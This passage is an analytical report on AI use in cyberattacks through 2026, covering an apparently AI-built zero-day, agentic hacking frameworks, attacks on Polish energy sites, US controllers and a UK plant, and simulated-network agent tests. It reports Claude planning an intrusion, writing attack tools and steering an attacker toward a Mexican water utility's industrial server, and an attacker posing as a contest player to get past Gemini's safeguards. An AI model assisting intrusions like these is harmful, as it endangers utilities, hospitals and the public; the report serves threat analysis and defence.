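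Her position was compatible with the cases already public. Neither Anthropic's November case nor the firewall attack combined high autonomy with a very large number of victims. In the November case, an agent did most of the work, but against only about 30 targets and with people approving the main steps. The firewall attacker reached hundreds of devices but used AI mainly to write plans and scripts.

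Joyce also described a China-based attacker who had asked Gemini for advice while pretending to take part in a capture-the-flag contest, a hacking competition on practice systems. Google updated its classifiers in response. Mitchell then quoted her as expecting to see "it very, very soon", probably meaning fully agentic attacks, though the article does not make this clear. Two weeks later, in its May report, Google wrote of attackers moving towards "industrial-scale application of generative models". This is consistent with her remark, because the phrase covers every use of AI, including writing phishing messages.

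In her April assessment, she did not discuss AI agents operating physical equipment. Her closest remark was that criminals no longer declare hospitals off limits.

### The argument over publishing the tools

Osama told iTnews that HexStrike was meant to give defenders the speed that attackers were starting to acquire. Attackers would use such tools to exploit new flaws sooner, but defenders could also use them to detect attacks and install fixes sooner. A review of Strix, a similar open-source tool, on a University of Nebraska at Omaha website likewise argues that software developers can use it to find flaws in their own applications before someone else does.

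The cost of professional testing strengthens this argument. A test typically costs $2,500 to $50,000, and testers fit about 71% of projects into a single week, according to figures cited by Peng and colleagues. A small hospital or water utility may be unable to pay for frequent tests. A free tool would solve only part of the problem, because somebody would still have to check the findings and repair the flaws, while an attacker can ignore false alarms and needs only one result that works.

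Supporters of publication can also argue that attackers would build these systems anyway. The spies in Anthropic's November case built their own framework. The firewall attacker was using HexStrike in December 2025 and replaced it within eight weeks with a custom system called ARXON, which used DeepSeek and Claude to generate attack plans, according to Assured (2026). But the second case also supports opponents of publication, because AWS rated the attacker's skill as low to medium, and HexStrike, a free working example, may have made ARXON easier to build.

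Opponents worry most about people who could not have built such tools themselves. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) pointed to HexStrike and to Villager, a tool from the Chinese company Cyberspike, as signs that such software was increasingly available to anyone for free. Its later essay *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026) predicted that people would share AI models that lack safeguards, much as unskilled hackers have long shared ready-made attack programs. The later essay went too far in calling small open models "just as good" as the leading ones, since Fabian's forecast in August still put open-weight models months behind.

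The strong results of ordinary coding agents weaken the case against publishing specialised frameworks. If Claude Code with a short instruction outperforms most of them, keeping them secret would deny attackers fairly little. The model is harder to replace than the framework, at least until attackers can run a good enough model privately.

Withdrawing a tool after its release does not achieve much either. The Chinese security company ThreatBook acquired CyberStrikeAI in September 2026 and removed the open-source version two months later because attackers were using it. GitHub users had already made more than 1,300 copies, and some independent copies stayed online, according to The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026). By then Italian and Swiss authorities were warning about attacks with CyberStrikeAI and similar tools such as ARTEX, CAIRN and PentAGI.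 Italy's cyber-response team thought that agents let even poorly organised attackers work at a scale that previously required skilled people.

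## May and June 2026: the first zero-day exploit traced to AI

On 11 May 2026 Google announced that it had, for the first time, found a zero-day exploit that criminals seemed to have developed with AI. Installing updates promptly does not protect a hospital or power company from a zero-day. Intruders in the earlier cases had mostly relied on weak or stolen passwords, known flaws and ordinary testing tools.

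Several prominent cybercriminals had been planning together to attack many organisations at once. When Google examined the exploits connected with the plan, it found one for a previously unknown flaw in a popular open-source tool for managing computer systems through a web browser. Google did not name the tool, the criminals or the intended victims.

### A mistaken assumption about trust

The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity after the password, such as a code from the user's phone. The criminals still needed a valid username and password, but stolen passwords are easy to buy, and two-factor authentication exists largely to make them useless.

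The flaw was a mistake in the tool's logic. Its developer had written into the code a fixed assumption that something could be trusted, which contradicted the tool's rule about the second check. An office building would have a similar flaw if it required a pass from everyone but gave its guards a standing exception that a stranger could meet.

Conventional scanners tend to miss flaws like this. Fuzzers, a common type, feed a program huge amounts of odd input and wait for it to crash. Another type reads the code without running it and looks for dangerous patterns, such as a sensitive operation that uses unchecked input from outside the program. A mistaken exception in a login procedure doesn't cause a crash or fit such a pattern, because the program does exactly what its developer wrote.

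To find the mistake, someone has to work out what the developer meant. Google argued that leading language models are good at this because they can detect contradictions between a rule and its exceptions, although they still struggle with the complicated permission systems of large companies. Competent human reviewers can also find such flaws, but they are expensive and read slowly.

### The evidence that a model was involved

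Google had "high confidence" that the criminals had used an AI model both to find the flaw and to develop the exploit. The evidence it published came from the exploit's code, which was full of tutorial-style comments and had detailed help menus, a textbook layout and an invented severity score. The score is perhaps the oddest detail, because security organisations normally rate a flaw after someone has reported it, and nobody had reported this one.

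These signs are better evidence that AI wrote the code than that it found the flaw. A person could have spotted the mistake and then asked a model to write the exploit. The type of flaw fits Google's account but doesn't establish who or what found it.

John Hultquist, GTIG's chief analyst, said Google had other indicators but declined to discuss them, according to *Google Says Criminal Hackers Used A.I. to Find a Major Software Flaw*, traeai's repost of a New York Times story. Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency (NSA), reviewed the findings before publication. He warned that it can be hard to tell whether a person or a machine wrote a piece of code, but called Google's clues "the closest thing yet to a fingerprint at the crime scene". He too was talking mainly about the code. It seems safe to accept that a model wrote much of the exploit. A model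 probably also helped find the flaw, though that is less certain.

The criminals' requests to the model would be much better evidence, but Google probably never saw them. It did not believe the criminals had used Gemini. O'Brien (2026) reported in *‘It’s here’* that they had most likely not used Claude Mythos either, a model that Anthropic had given only to selected organisations. Google did not say which model they used.

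Some practitioners thought the case mattered less than the headlines suggested. *The First AI-Built Zero-Day Is Not the Interesting Part*, a post on the security blog Unmitigated Risk, accepted Google's finding and credited the model with real discovery work, but argued that the criminals had failed at the next step because their exploit still looked like a tutorial. This argument is weak as it stands, since comments and tidy formatting do not stop code from working.

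The same post makes the better point that investigators will learn less and less from finding AI-style code, or not finding it, if some attackers add it on purpose and careful ones delete it. Google's May report also described CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, two malicious programs that suspected Russian hackers used against Ukrainian organisations. Both contained harmless filler code, apparently written by a model, to disguise what the programs did. LONGSTREAM had 32 pieces of code that checked the computer's daylight saving setting.

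### How close the attack came

Google notified law enforcement and the tool's maker, which issued a fix. Google wrote in its May report that its discovery "may have prevented" the exploit's use. In June, Sandra Joyce told Congress more firmly that Google and the maker had fixed the flaw before mass exploitation could occur. Her statement does not rule out a few earlier attacks, although O'Brien reported that Google had disrupted the operation before it did any damage.

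Errors in the criminals' implementation probably also interfered with their use of the exploit, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). This supports the blog's view that they were bad at the practical part, and makes Google's cautious wording in May look more accurate than later accounts of a narrow escape.

The plan for a mass attack is typical of how criminals use zero-days. They have to reveal themselves to a victim to demand money, as a comment in Help Net Security's *Google researchers uncover criminal zero-day exploit likely built with AI* (2026) pointed out. They therefore gain little by keeping a flaw secret for long, and do better by hitting many organisations before the maker can respond. Hultquist thought this was why criminals were among those with the most to gain from AI's speed, whereas government spies usually work slowly and quietly.

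A hospital could therefore have become a victim just by using the affected administration tool. Google did not link the exploit to industrial equipment in anything it published. The tool is part of an organisation's office systems, not its control network.

### The other cases in the May report

APT45, a North Korean military hacking group, had sent a model thousands of repetitive requests to analyse publicly known flaws and check whether sample exploits for them worked. Google thought this gave the group a larger and more reliable stock of exploits than it could practically have managed without AI. The method does not need a very reliable model, because the group can test the answers and keep only those that pass, even if most are useless.

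Axios' *AI-assisted hacking is already here, Google warns* described APT45 as testing thousands of exploits, but Google counted requests, many of which may have concerned the same exploit. Google didn't report that APT45 had used any of the results against a victim. Since the flaws were already known, an organisation that installs updates promptly would face much less risk from this work than from a zero-day.

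A suspected Chinese group had used agents against real targets, a Japanese technology firm and a well-known East Asian cybersecurity platform. It used HexStrike with a memory system that recorded what the agent had found out about the target, so the agent could choose its next tool without starting again each time. The group also used Strix to look for vulnerabilities and check that they were real.

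This was a clear escalation from February, when Google had reported only that APT31 claimed to be trying out HexStrike. But the agents were doing reconnaissance and testing, and Google did not report a break-in. Google wrote that the case "suggests a transition" to attacks that need little human oversight, which is about as much as one case can support.

Google also described hackers preparing attacks on equipment between an organisation and the internet. One group, UNC2814, told Gemini to act as a security expert and examine the software inside TP-Link routers, as well as programs that use a file-transfer standard common in the car industry. Such work could eventually help someone get into a factory's office network. Google again reported research, not an attack.

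The PROMPTSPY malware for Android phones gave a model more control over a victim's device. It sent Gemini a description of the screen, and Gemini returned instructions on where to tap or swipe. The malware could also record the victim's PIN or unlock pattern and block attempts to uninstall it. Google disabled the accounts and other assets behind the malware and found no apps containing it in the official Google store. The company did not say how many victims there were.

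Most of these hackers depended on commercial models, and some were preparing for the possibility that their accounts would be shut down. Google found Chinese groups experimenting with software that registers AI accounts automatically or combines many accounts at several companies. Google usually responds by shutting down accounts, but this may only delay a group that has dozens more.

**TeamPCP.** The best-documented damage in the May report came from an attack on AI software. In late March 2026 the criminal group TeamPCP, which Google tracks as UNC6780, claimed responsibility for tampering with several popular software projects, including LiteLLM, which companies use to connect their programs to models from different AI providers, and Trivy, a vulnerability scanner.

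TeamPCP hid malware in these projects to steal passwords and access keys from the systems other companies use to build their software. TeamPCP then made money from the keys by working with ransomware and extortion groups. Mandiant investigated numerous incidents connected with the campaign, so the evidence of harm comes from actual victims. Google did not report that TeamPCP used AI for any of this.

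Part of the danger came from a security tool that the victims had chosen to install. A hospital that buys software from a company using one of these projects could be exposed even if its staff have never heard of LiteLLM or Trivy.

Reuters reporters Vicens and Tabahriti described the techniques in the report as still at an early stage. That fairly describes the agents and the AI-built exploit, but not TeamPCP's campaign, which used older methods that already worked.

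### Joyce's testimony on 4 June

Three and a half weeks later, Joyce testified before the House subcommittee on cybersecurity and infrastructure protection. She said in her written statement that Google was particularly worried about two future scenarios. In the first, a "deluge of vulnerabilities", attackers use AI to find and exploit flaws faster than defenders can repair them. In the second, an attacker uses agents to run many cheap, fast operations at once and overwhelms security teams that work at human speed.

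There was already good evidence for the deluge. Jack Cable, who runs the software-security company Corridor and used to work at CISA, told the same hearing that Anthropic had reported more than 1,500 flaws found with Mythos. By 22 May, software makers had fixed only 6% of them. Some of the reports were probably too recent for a fix, but an attacker who finds the same flaw can exploit it in the meantime.

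Cable was less sure that the deluge would continue. The developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had found just one new vulnerability with Mythos, and he called the evidence on whether discoveries would level off "mixed". He also stressed that attackers were mostly exploiting types of flaw that specialists had known about for decades, though he thought AI changed the speed and scale. His company sells a way of preventing such flaws in AI-written code, so he had a commercial interest in the solution he recommended, but no obvious one in playing down the novelty of the threat.

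Later findings fit Joyce's concern. *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026), published in September, concluded that AI was measurably changing how fast people find and exploit flaws. *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) describes a framework, disclosed by Google in November, that analyzes security patches to produce exploits. The tool attacks flaws that already have a fix, so slow patching may turn out to be a bigger part of the problem than zero-days.

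Joyce had less evidence for her claim that agentic attacks "can move rapidly through a network". The agents in her own example had only probed their targets from outside. She did not cite the spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, which would have been a better example. By November 2026, Google was reporting that both state groups and criminals were increasingly using frameworks with several agents (Arghire, 2026, *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says*).

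Chris Meserole heads the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit supported by Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and three other technology companies. He told the hearing that AI's hacking abilities had followed a trend visible for nearly two years rather than suddenly jumping, and that policymakers should treat their own surprise as the problem.

Meserole also said the trend matters for infrastructure because automation reduces the effort of attacking small water utilities, energy companies and healthcare providers. Their defences are often weak, but skilled attackers may not have thought them worth the effort before. Disruption seems more likely to come from attacks like these than from a sophisticated attack on a well-defended grid, although Meserole acknowledged that nobody yet knows which kinds of attacker will gain most from AI.

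### Whether a good harness can replace a better model

Much of the hearing concerned Mythos and the danger of releasing such a powerful model. Joyce interrupted to say that attackers did not need it. She said a cybercriminal had built a harness and was already writing an exploit without access to the models under discussion (transcript in Hendrix, 2026, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*).

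A harness can make up for a model's weaknesses by checking its work. It can divide a large program into small parts, have the model look at each one, test every suspected flaw on a copy of the program and discard the false alarms. Even a model that is usually wrong can be useful this way, if the tests are well designed and take few resources to run.

Joyce's example is hard to assess. Google did not mention a harness in the zero-day case in its May report, and it never identified the model. Even without access to Mythos, the criminals may have used the best model on sale at the time rather than a weak one.

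Research by defenders gives her general claim better support. Meserole pointed out that in 2025 a team at the University of California, Berkeley, found 15 zero-days with GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, models that were more than a year old by the time of the hearing. Google's Big Sleep agent had found about 20 by August 2025. The researchers were experts, but prominent cybercriminals may be too.

Attackers also seem to be putting effort into the tools they use with AI models. Google saw hackers experimenting with an add-on for Claude that contains more than 85,000 real vulnerability cases, collected by a Chinese bug-bounty platform between 2010 and 2016. The add-on gives the model examples of past mistakes to look for, including logic errors it might otherwise miss.

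But better models make a large difference. According to Cable, Mozilla found 22 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser with Claude Opus 4.6 and later fixed 271 that it attributed to Mythos, about twelve times as many. The comparison is rough because the two searches may not have been equally thorough. Ordinary coding agents also did well in Peng and colleagues' tests, which supports the same conclusion.

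Hultquist wrote that each new generation of models "will reduce the need for expert-developed harnesses", according to Insurance Business' *Google warns*. A skilled group can already find some zero-days with an older model. A stronger model lets less skilled people find them too, and helps everyone find more flaws. Keeping the strongest models away from criminals would therefore reduce the number of capable attackers, but it would not stop those who can build a good harness.

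### What states may already have

Joyce told Congress that the criminals' exploit was the only AI-developed zero-day Google had confirmed in an attacker's possession. She said Google could infer that states were doing "significant research in this area" and expected that other such zero-days were already in use, but she did not say that any particular state had one. Hultquist argued that if criminals were doing this, well-funded state hackers probably were too. He called the case "the tip of the iceberg" but did not estimate how many other cases there were.

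The inference about research is almost certainly right. APT45's requests and UNC2814's work on routers are both examples of such research, but neither shows that a state has produced a working zero-day.

At least one state has probably also developed a zero-day with AI's help. Governments employed skilled people to find unknown flaws long before language models existed, and the Berkeley results show that models could help with this work by 2025. Fabian's argument that careful attackers distrust unpredictable agents is weak here, because a group can search for flaws on its own computers, where a mistake alerts nobody.

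Google's failure to find a second case is weak evidence against this. Google identified the first case partly because the criminals left obvious signs of AI in their code, which a professional intelligence service would probably remove. Spies also use their exploits on fewer targets, which gives investigators fewer chances to find one.

The same reasoning makes the claim hard to disprove, which is a good reason not to rely on it heavily. One criminal case cannot show how many AI-developed zero-days exist, which states have them or whether anyone has used one against a power grid. Joyce's expectation that others were already in use is plausible, but it was unconfirmed in June 2026. Her testimony did not identify any zero-day made with AI that worked against industrial equipment.

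Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, warned at the hearing that the US government might use early access to powerful models to collect vulnerabilities and keep them secret for surveillance, leaving infrastructure exposed. He cited EternalBlue, an exploit that the NSA developed and later lost control of. Russian military hackers then used it in the NotPetya attack.

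## Attacks on power, industry and hospitals up to July 2026

The attackers who disrupted hospitals, power plants and water utilities in 2025 and the first seven months of 2026 do not seem to have needed zero-day exploits made with AI. Where investigators have explained how the attackers got in, it was usually through a weak password or a device exposed to the internet. In the only well-documented break-in where AI helped an attacker approach industrial equipment, the attacker failed to reach it.

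### Two routes to disruption

The easier way to disrupt a hospital or factory is to lock the office computers it depends on. Ransomware works much the same way in a hospital as in a law firm, so the criminals don't need to know anything about medicine. Victims often add to the disruption by switching off their own systems to contain the attack. The British carmaker Jaguar Land Rover did this after a cyberattack at the end of August 2025, and its factories stopped production for about five weeks.

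The other route is to reach the OT and change what the equipment does. The usual target is a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small, rugged computer that reads sensors and switches pumps, valves or motors according to a stored program. After crossing from the office network into the control network, the attacker has to find the right controllers and work out what each one does. An intruder who finds the number 47 in a controller's memory can't tell from that alone whether it is a tank level, a temperature or a motor speed. The attacker also has to get past alarms, automatic shutdown systems and staff who can run the equipment by hand.

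Breaking a controller is much easier than making it do a specific harmful thing. An intruder can delete the controller's software with little understanding of the plant, but the machine it supervises may keep running. An intruder who wants to overfill a tank while the operators' screens look normal has to understand the process.

AI can shorten this kind of study. Markus Mueller of Nozomi Networks, which sells security for industrial systems, said attackers might once have had to obtain the devices or read through technical manuals, according to Axios' *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (2026). A model can explain a manual in seconds, but it can explain how a particular plant is wired only if the attacker has stolen the plant's documents or can read its controllers.

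All of this assumes that the plant's owner has separated the controllers from outside networks. Many owners haven't, and attackers using the second route can then reach the controllers in few steps.

### A hospital group in Ohio

Kettering Health, which runs 14 medical centres in Ohio, lost access to many of its computer systems on 20 May 2025. It cancelled elective procedures, its call centre stopped working, and ambulances took some patients elsewhere. Its emergency departments stayed open. The group restored the main parts of its electronic records system on 2 June.

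A ransomware gang called Interlock claimed responsibility and published files it said it had stolen. Kettering later reported that the intruders had access to its network from 9 April, so defenders had almost six weeks to notice them. It did not publicly explain how they got in. AI had no known role, and the attackers forced Kettering to cancel operations without needing to reach any medical equipment.

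Joyce said in April, as Mitchell reported, that criminals no longer declare hospitals off limits. His remark is evidence about what criminals say, and their promises were never reliable. In March 2020, some ransomware gangs promised to spare hospitals during the pandemic, but the gang behind the Ryuk ransomware kept attacking them. Because many gangs ignored the taboo, its loss probably matters less to hospitals than the number of people who can now carry out an attack.

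That number is hard to measure. The security firm Cynet counted 1,011 organisations that ransomware groups named as victims in August 2026, a record, with manufacturing the most targeted sector (*August 2026 Cyberthreat Intel Report*, 2026). The count comes from the criminals' websites, so it includes any false claims and leaves out victims who paid before the gang named them. It also does not measure how many of the attackers used AI.

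### Polish energy sites, December 2025

On 29 December 2025, during snowstorms and freezing weather, attackers tried to destroy equipment and data across Poland's energy sector. They hit at least 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company, and a heat and power plant that serves almost half a million customers. CERT Polska, the national computer emergency response team, compared the attacks to arson in its *Energy Sector Incident Report*.

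Every wind and solar site had a firewall that accepted remote logins from the internet without multi-factor authentication. Some had also had serious known flaws, sometimes for long periods. The attackers reset the devices on the day of the attack, which erased much of the evidence, so CERT Polska could not establish exactly how they first got in. The industry often uses the same passwords at several sites, so one stolen password may have given the attackers access to many of them.

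The attackers found controllers that still had their factory-set passwords. They loaded damaged software onto some, which made them restart endlessly, and deleted the files on others. The farms lost contact with the local grid operators but kept generating electricity. According to CERT Polska, even losing all 30 farms would not have destabilised the Polish grid at the time.

The destruction was at least partly automated. Devices failed in the order of their network addresses, and when an attempt was unsuccessful, the attack did not continue to later addresses in that part of the network. This is weak evidence of an ordinary script, since an AI agent would probably have tried something else.

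Suspicious activity at the large heat and power plant had begun in March 2025. Intruders stole passwords and took a particular interest in industrial systems. In December, security software detected and blocked the attackers' data-destroying malware. CERT Polska could not confirm that the same group was responsible for the activity early and late in the year.

CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026), published in August, disclosed that the attackers had also shut down a steam turbine and a water treatment system at a smaller plant, which heats the homes of 50,000 people. The operators reacted quickly enough to keep the heat on. The outage was short, but it shows that the attackers could stop large equipment as well as the computers that monitor it.

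Investigators took more than three months to work out how the attackers did it. The heating plant used a private cellular network, which connects remote equipment through the mobile phone system instead of the public internet. A faulty setting allowed any device on the network to communicate with any other, so attackers who had access to a wind farm could cross from there to the plant. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* traces the route stage by stage. CERT Polska believes this was the first real attack of its kind, and found that the same setting is common in Poland. A plant's owner could easily have believed that these controllers were isolated.

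Investigators agree that the attackers were probably Russian but disagree about which group they belonged to. Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian-Linked Hackers Accessed Polish Power Plant OT Network Through Private APN* names Sandworm, the military hackers behind NotPetya. The industrial security company Dragos blamed a group it calls Electrum, according to daily.dev's *State-affiliated hackers set up for critical OT attacks*. Electrum overlaps with Sandworm. CERT Polska found a closer match with the servers of another Russian group, often called Berserk Bear.

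AI is suspected of playing a role in only one part of the operation. A language model may have written the central function of the malware that destroyed files at the manufacturing company, The Hacker News (2026) reported. A program that overwrites files is not difficult to write, so a model would have saved the attackers hours at most. AI has no known connection to the damaged controllers or the stopped turbine.

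### A Mexican water utility, January 2026

The best-documented case of AI helping an attacker approach OT began as an ordinary data theft. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker broke into several Mexican government organisations. Gambit Security recovered a large collection of the attacker's materials and asked Dragos to examine one victim, the Monterrey area's water and drainage utility.

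Dragos' *AI in the Breach* draws on more than 350 of these files, mostly malicious scripts written by AI. The attacker used Claude to plan the intrusion and to write and improve the tools, and used OpenAI's GPT models to process stolen data and write it up in Spanish. The main program Claude wrote had 17,000 lines and 49 modules. Its techniques were already public, but Claude built and repaired the tools in hours rather than the days or weeks Dragos would have expected.

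After getting into the utility's office network, the attacker told Claude to explore it. Claude found a server that passed information between the office computers and the industrial systems, recognised what it was and rated it a valuable target. SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion* reports that the attacker had not asked Claude to look for industrial systems and showed no real knowledge of them.

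The server's web page required a single password. Claude read the manufacturer's documentation, compiled a list of likely passwords and ran two rounds of automated guesses, all of which failed. The attacker went back to stealing data, and Dragos found no sign that anyone had reached a control system.

Claude told the attacker that the server mattered, which gave them a reason to try to break into a system they would otherwise have ignored. The case is more worrying than its result suggests, because many more criminals can break into an office network than can recognise industrial software.

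But recognising a server is much easier than operating a water system. Even with the right password, the attacker would have had to learn which pumps and valves the system controlled and what would happen if they changed. Claude might have helped with that, but there is no evidence of this from the case. Dragos wrote that it had not seen attackers use AI agents to disrupt infrastructure autonomously, and that models gave attackers no new abilities specific to OT.

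Dragos, which sells monitoring for industrial networks, also argued that companies relying only on prevention will become less safe and need such monitoring. In this case a password, one of the most basic forms of prevention, kept the attacker out. The advice may still be right where a utility's password is weaker or an attacker has already got past it.

### Industrial controllers in the United States

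Hackers linked to Iran have shown most clearly in this period that outsiders can change what equipment does. The FBI and six other agencies issued the advisory *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026) in April and updated it on 22 July. It describes disruption in water, energy and local government since at least March.

The attackers looked for badly configured controllers connected directly to the internet. They then used the manufacturers' programming software, which plant engineers also use, to copy the controllers' programs and change or delete parts of them. Some changes disabled alarms and emergency shutdowns, so equipment could become unsafe without any warning. At one victim, the altered program overrode only the instructions that kept the equipment within safe limits.

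This is close to the danger in the August warning, since the attackers used a legitimate tool against physical equipment. But the tool was engineering software, not a security-testing tool, and the agencies did not mention AI when they described the method. The selective change at the one victim suggests somebody had studied the program. Hackers working for Iran's Revolutionary Guard had already compromised at least 75 devices in a similar campaign that began in November 2023.

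In July 2026 a coordinated attack hit more than 30 community water utilities. It caused flooding and loss of pressure, and some utilities told people to boil their water or had to run their equipment by hand, according to Security Buzz's *UK Power Plant Cyberattack Comes Amid Wider OT Security Warnings*. The FBI has not publicly blamed Iran for the attack, although many commentators have.

Officials first described the use of AI in these attacks in August. NSA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), written with CISA, the FBI and two other agencies, reported that attackers were using AI-generated scripts against Siemens controllers in the United States. The attackers found exposed controllers through services that catalogue devices on the internet. Their scripts combined code from an AI model with publicly available software for communicating with the controllers,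 and looked like ordinary monitoring tools. The scripts could read and change a controller's memory and program.

The agencies judged that the attackers were exploring their targets, testing their methods on particular models and preparing to cause disruption later. They did not name the attackers, explain how they knew that AI had written the scripts, or describe any facility that the scripts had disrupted. They wrote that AI was "dramatically reducing" the expertise and time needed to write such tools. This is plausible because the public software already handles the hardest part of the communication and an AI model can write the rest.

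Axios noted that the controllers targeted by the scripts had played a key role in the attacks on water systems. That is reason to suspect, but not proof, that AI helped in those attacks too. Different attackers can pick the same common device, and the Iranian campaign shows that ordinary engineering software is enough to carry out an attack. An exposed controller with no proper password was easy to attack before AI, so the new scripts probably matter most to attackers who have never worked with one.

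### The British power plant, July 2026

A cyberattack also shut down a small British power plant for four days in July. The Telegraph first reported the attack on 22 August and blamed hackers linked to Iran. Envirotec's *Iran-linked cyber attack reportedly shuts UK energy generator for four days* (2026) reported that Michael Shanks, the energy minister, confirmed an incident at a generator he called "tiny" and said that "nobody lost power".

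The government has not named the plant, nobody has disclosed how the attackers got in, and AI is not known to have been involved. Media reports describe a gas-fired plant of about 15 megawatts that runs when demand is high, according to LevelBlue's *Energy Disruption in UK Critical Infrastructure and the Growing OT Cyber Threat*.

It isn't clear how the attack stopped the plant. The attackers may have reached the controllers and stopped it directly, or they may have broken into ordinary computers, after which the operator shut the plant down as a precaution or could not run it without those computers. Graeme Stewart of Check Point argued that the attackers had shown they could get inside Britain's energy infrastructure "and stop it working". That fairly describes the outcome, but nobody outside the investigation can say whether the attackers knew how to operate the plant.

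The government has not attributed the attack to anyone, according to Stan's *Iran-linked hackers shut down a UK power plant for four days* (2026). Some coverage still treated Iran's responsibility as settled, including TechRadar's *How did Iran manage to knock a UK power generator offline*. Mueller told Axios he had medium confidence that the same attackers were behind the British and American cases, but Security Buzz pointed out that no public evidence connects the cases.

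Robert M. Lee, the head of Dragos, warned that another country could be imitating Iran. "It's probably Iran. But probably isn't enough in geopolitics," he wrote, according to SecurityWeek's *Iran-Linked Hackers Shut Down UK Power Plant for Four Days*. That level of confidence seems right. Iran had a motive and a record of similar attacks, but nearly everything the public knows comes from one newspaper report.

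Nozomi Networks' *The UK Power Plant Shutdown and the Small-Operator Gap* quotes a government source who called the plant "less than a rounding error". Its 15 megawatts is about 0.03% of Britain's peak winter electricity demand, which is roughly 45,000 megawatts.

Others were more worried about repetition, including Phil Tonkin of Dragos, who wrote that such attacks are often "very repeatable" and that attackers could use them at scale. In August 2019 Britain lost almost 1,900 megawatts of generation within minutes, for reasons unrelated to hacking, and automatic protection cut off about a million customers. To cause a similar loss, attackers would have to stop around 125 plants of this size at nearly the same moment, while all of them were running. That would be very difficult by hand, but easier if many plants shared the same equipment, passwords or maintenance company, as some of the Polish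 sites apparently did.

*Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days* (Zorz, 2026) reports that James Griffiths, a former adviser to the intelligence agency GCHQ, thought four days could be quite a quick recovery, depending on the scale of the attack. SecurityWeek called it "simply too long". The damage is still secret, so neither judgement can be firm.

The plant was also too small to fall under the rules that require operators to report major incidents. Muhammad Yahya Patel of the security firm Huntress argued in TechRadar that officials may therefore underestimate how often attackers hit small energy companies. His concern applies to this whole record, because the only cases that become public are those that someone noticed, investigated and chose to disclose.

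### Intruders who wait

Some intruders get into infrastructure and then do nothing visible for years. Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed group that Microsoft publicly identified in May 2023, has broken into American communications, energy, transport and water organisations. US agencies wrote in February 2024 that it had kept access to some of them for at least five years. They concluded from its choice of victims, which did not fit ordinary spying, that the group was preparing to disrupt physical services in a future crisis or war.

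Volt Typhoon is hard to find because it brings in little software of its own. It usually enters through equipment at the edge of a network, steals passwords, and then uses the administration tools built into Windows. Security specialists call this "living off the land". When a spy runs a program that lists a computer's network connections, the record looks nearly the same as when a technician runs it for legitimate work. CERT Polska saw the attackers at the large Polish plant use built-in tools too.

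This is an older version of the problem with security-testing tools. Defenders cannot block every tool an intruder might use, because their own staff need some of them. They have to notice when the wrong person uses a tool, or when someone uses one at an odd time or on the wrong computer.

China's intrusions into American infrastructure have not caused outages, according to CSIS's *Iran Conflict Heightens Cyber Threats to U.S. Energy Infrastructure*. But Dragos found that a group it calls Voltzite, which overlaps with Volt Typhoon, had manipulated engineers' computers at US energy sites to learn what conditions would make a process shut down. An attacker planning to cause an outage would need that knowledge. AI has no known role in these intrusions.

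CSIS also cites reports that US Cyber Command turned power off and on in Venezuela in January 2026, during the operation to capture Nicolás Maduro. If those reports are accurate, at least one government can already control part of another country's electricity supply. AI would matter less to such a government than to groups that lack engineers, test equipment or years to prepare.

Dragos estimated that fewer than 10% of OT networks have any security monitoring, according to daily.dev's summary. Dragos has a commercial interest in that figure, but if it is even roughly right, the lack of known cases in which AI reached industrial equipment is weak evidence that there were none.

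### Tests on simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has tried to measure how far an AI agent could get in a cyberattack. It built practice networks, gave agents a starting point, tools and a goal, and counted the steps they completed without human help. One network imitates a large company's, and a complete attack on it takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to the theft of protected data. Another imitates an industrial site, where an agent has to complete seven steps to disrupt a control system.

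On the company network, the average rose from 1.7 steps for GPT-4o, released in 2024, to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Both models had the same limit on how much text they could read and write. Raising that limit tenfold improved results by up to 59%, so an attacker could get somewhat better results by paying for longer runs.

In April 2026 the institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish all 32 steps. It did so in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average.

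The industrial network was harder. The best models available in early 2026 completed an average of fewer than one and a half of its seven steps, and Mythos did not finish it in the April tests either. In May the institute reported that a newer version of Mythos had finished it in three of ten attempts. Stronger models have come out since then, so these scores are a better guide to how fast agents improved up to the middle of 2026 than to what they can do now.

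The simulations leave out much of what protects a real plant. Nobody monitors the simulated network, and setting off an alarm has no consequences for the agent. The designers also made sure that a route to the goal exists. No such route was guaranteed in Monterrey, where Claude got stuck at a password. On a real control network, a careless scan could crash a controller and alert the staff before the agent had learned anything useful.

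These omissions make the results a poor guide to an attack on a large power company with a good security team. They are a better guide to an attack on a small water utility, where the absence of defenders is fairly realistic if nobody monitors the control network and the controllers have factory passwords.

### How much time there is to patch

The Zero Day Clock, a project that tracks how quickly attackers use newly disclosed flaws, puts the average time from disclosure to first exploitation at 1.6 days in 2026, down from 1.3 years in 2020. Estimates vary a lot. Google's Mandiant reported an average of about 44 days for 2020–21 and five days for 2023. Its averages since then are negative, meaning that exploitation began, on average, before the fix came out. If attackers start using a flaw 1.6 days after disclosure, a hospital that installs updates every 30 days could be exposed for up to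 about 28 days, and a plant that can update only during one yearly shutdown could be exposed for nearly a year.

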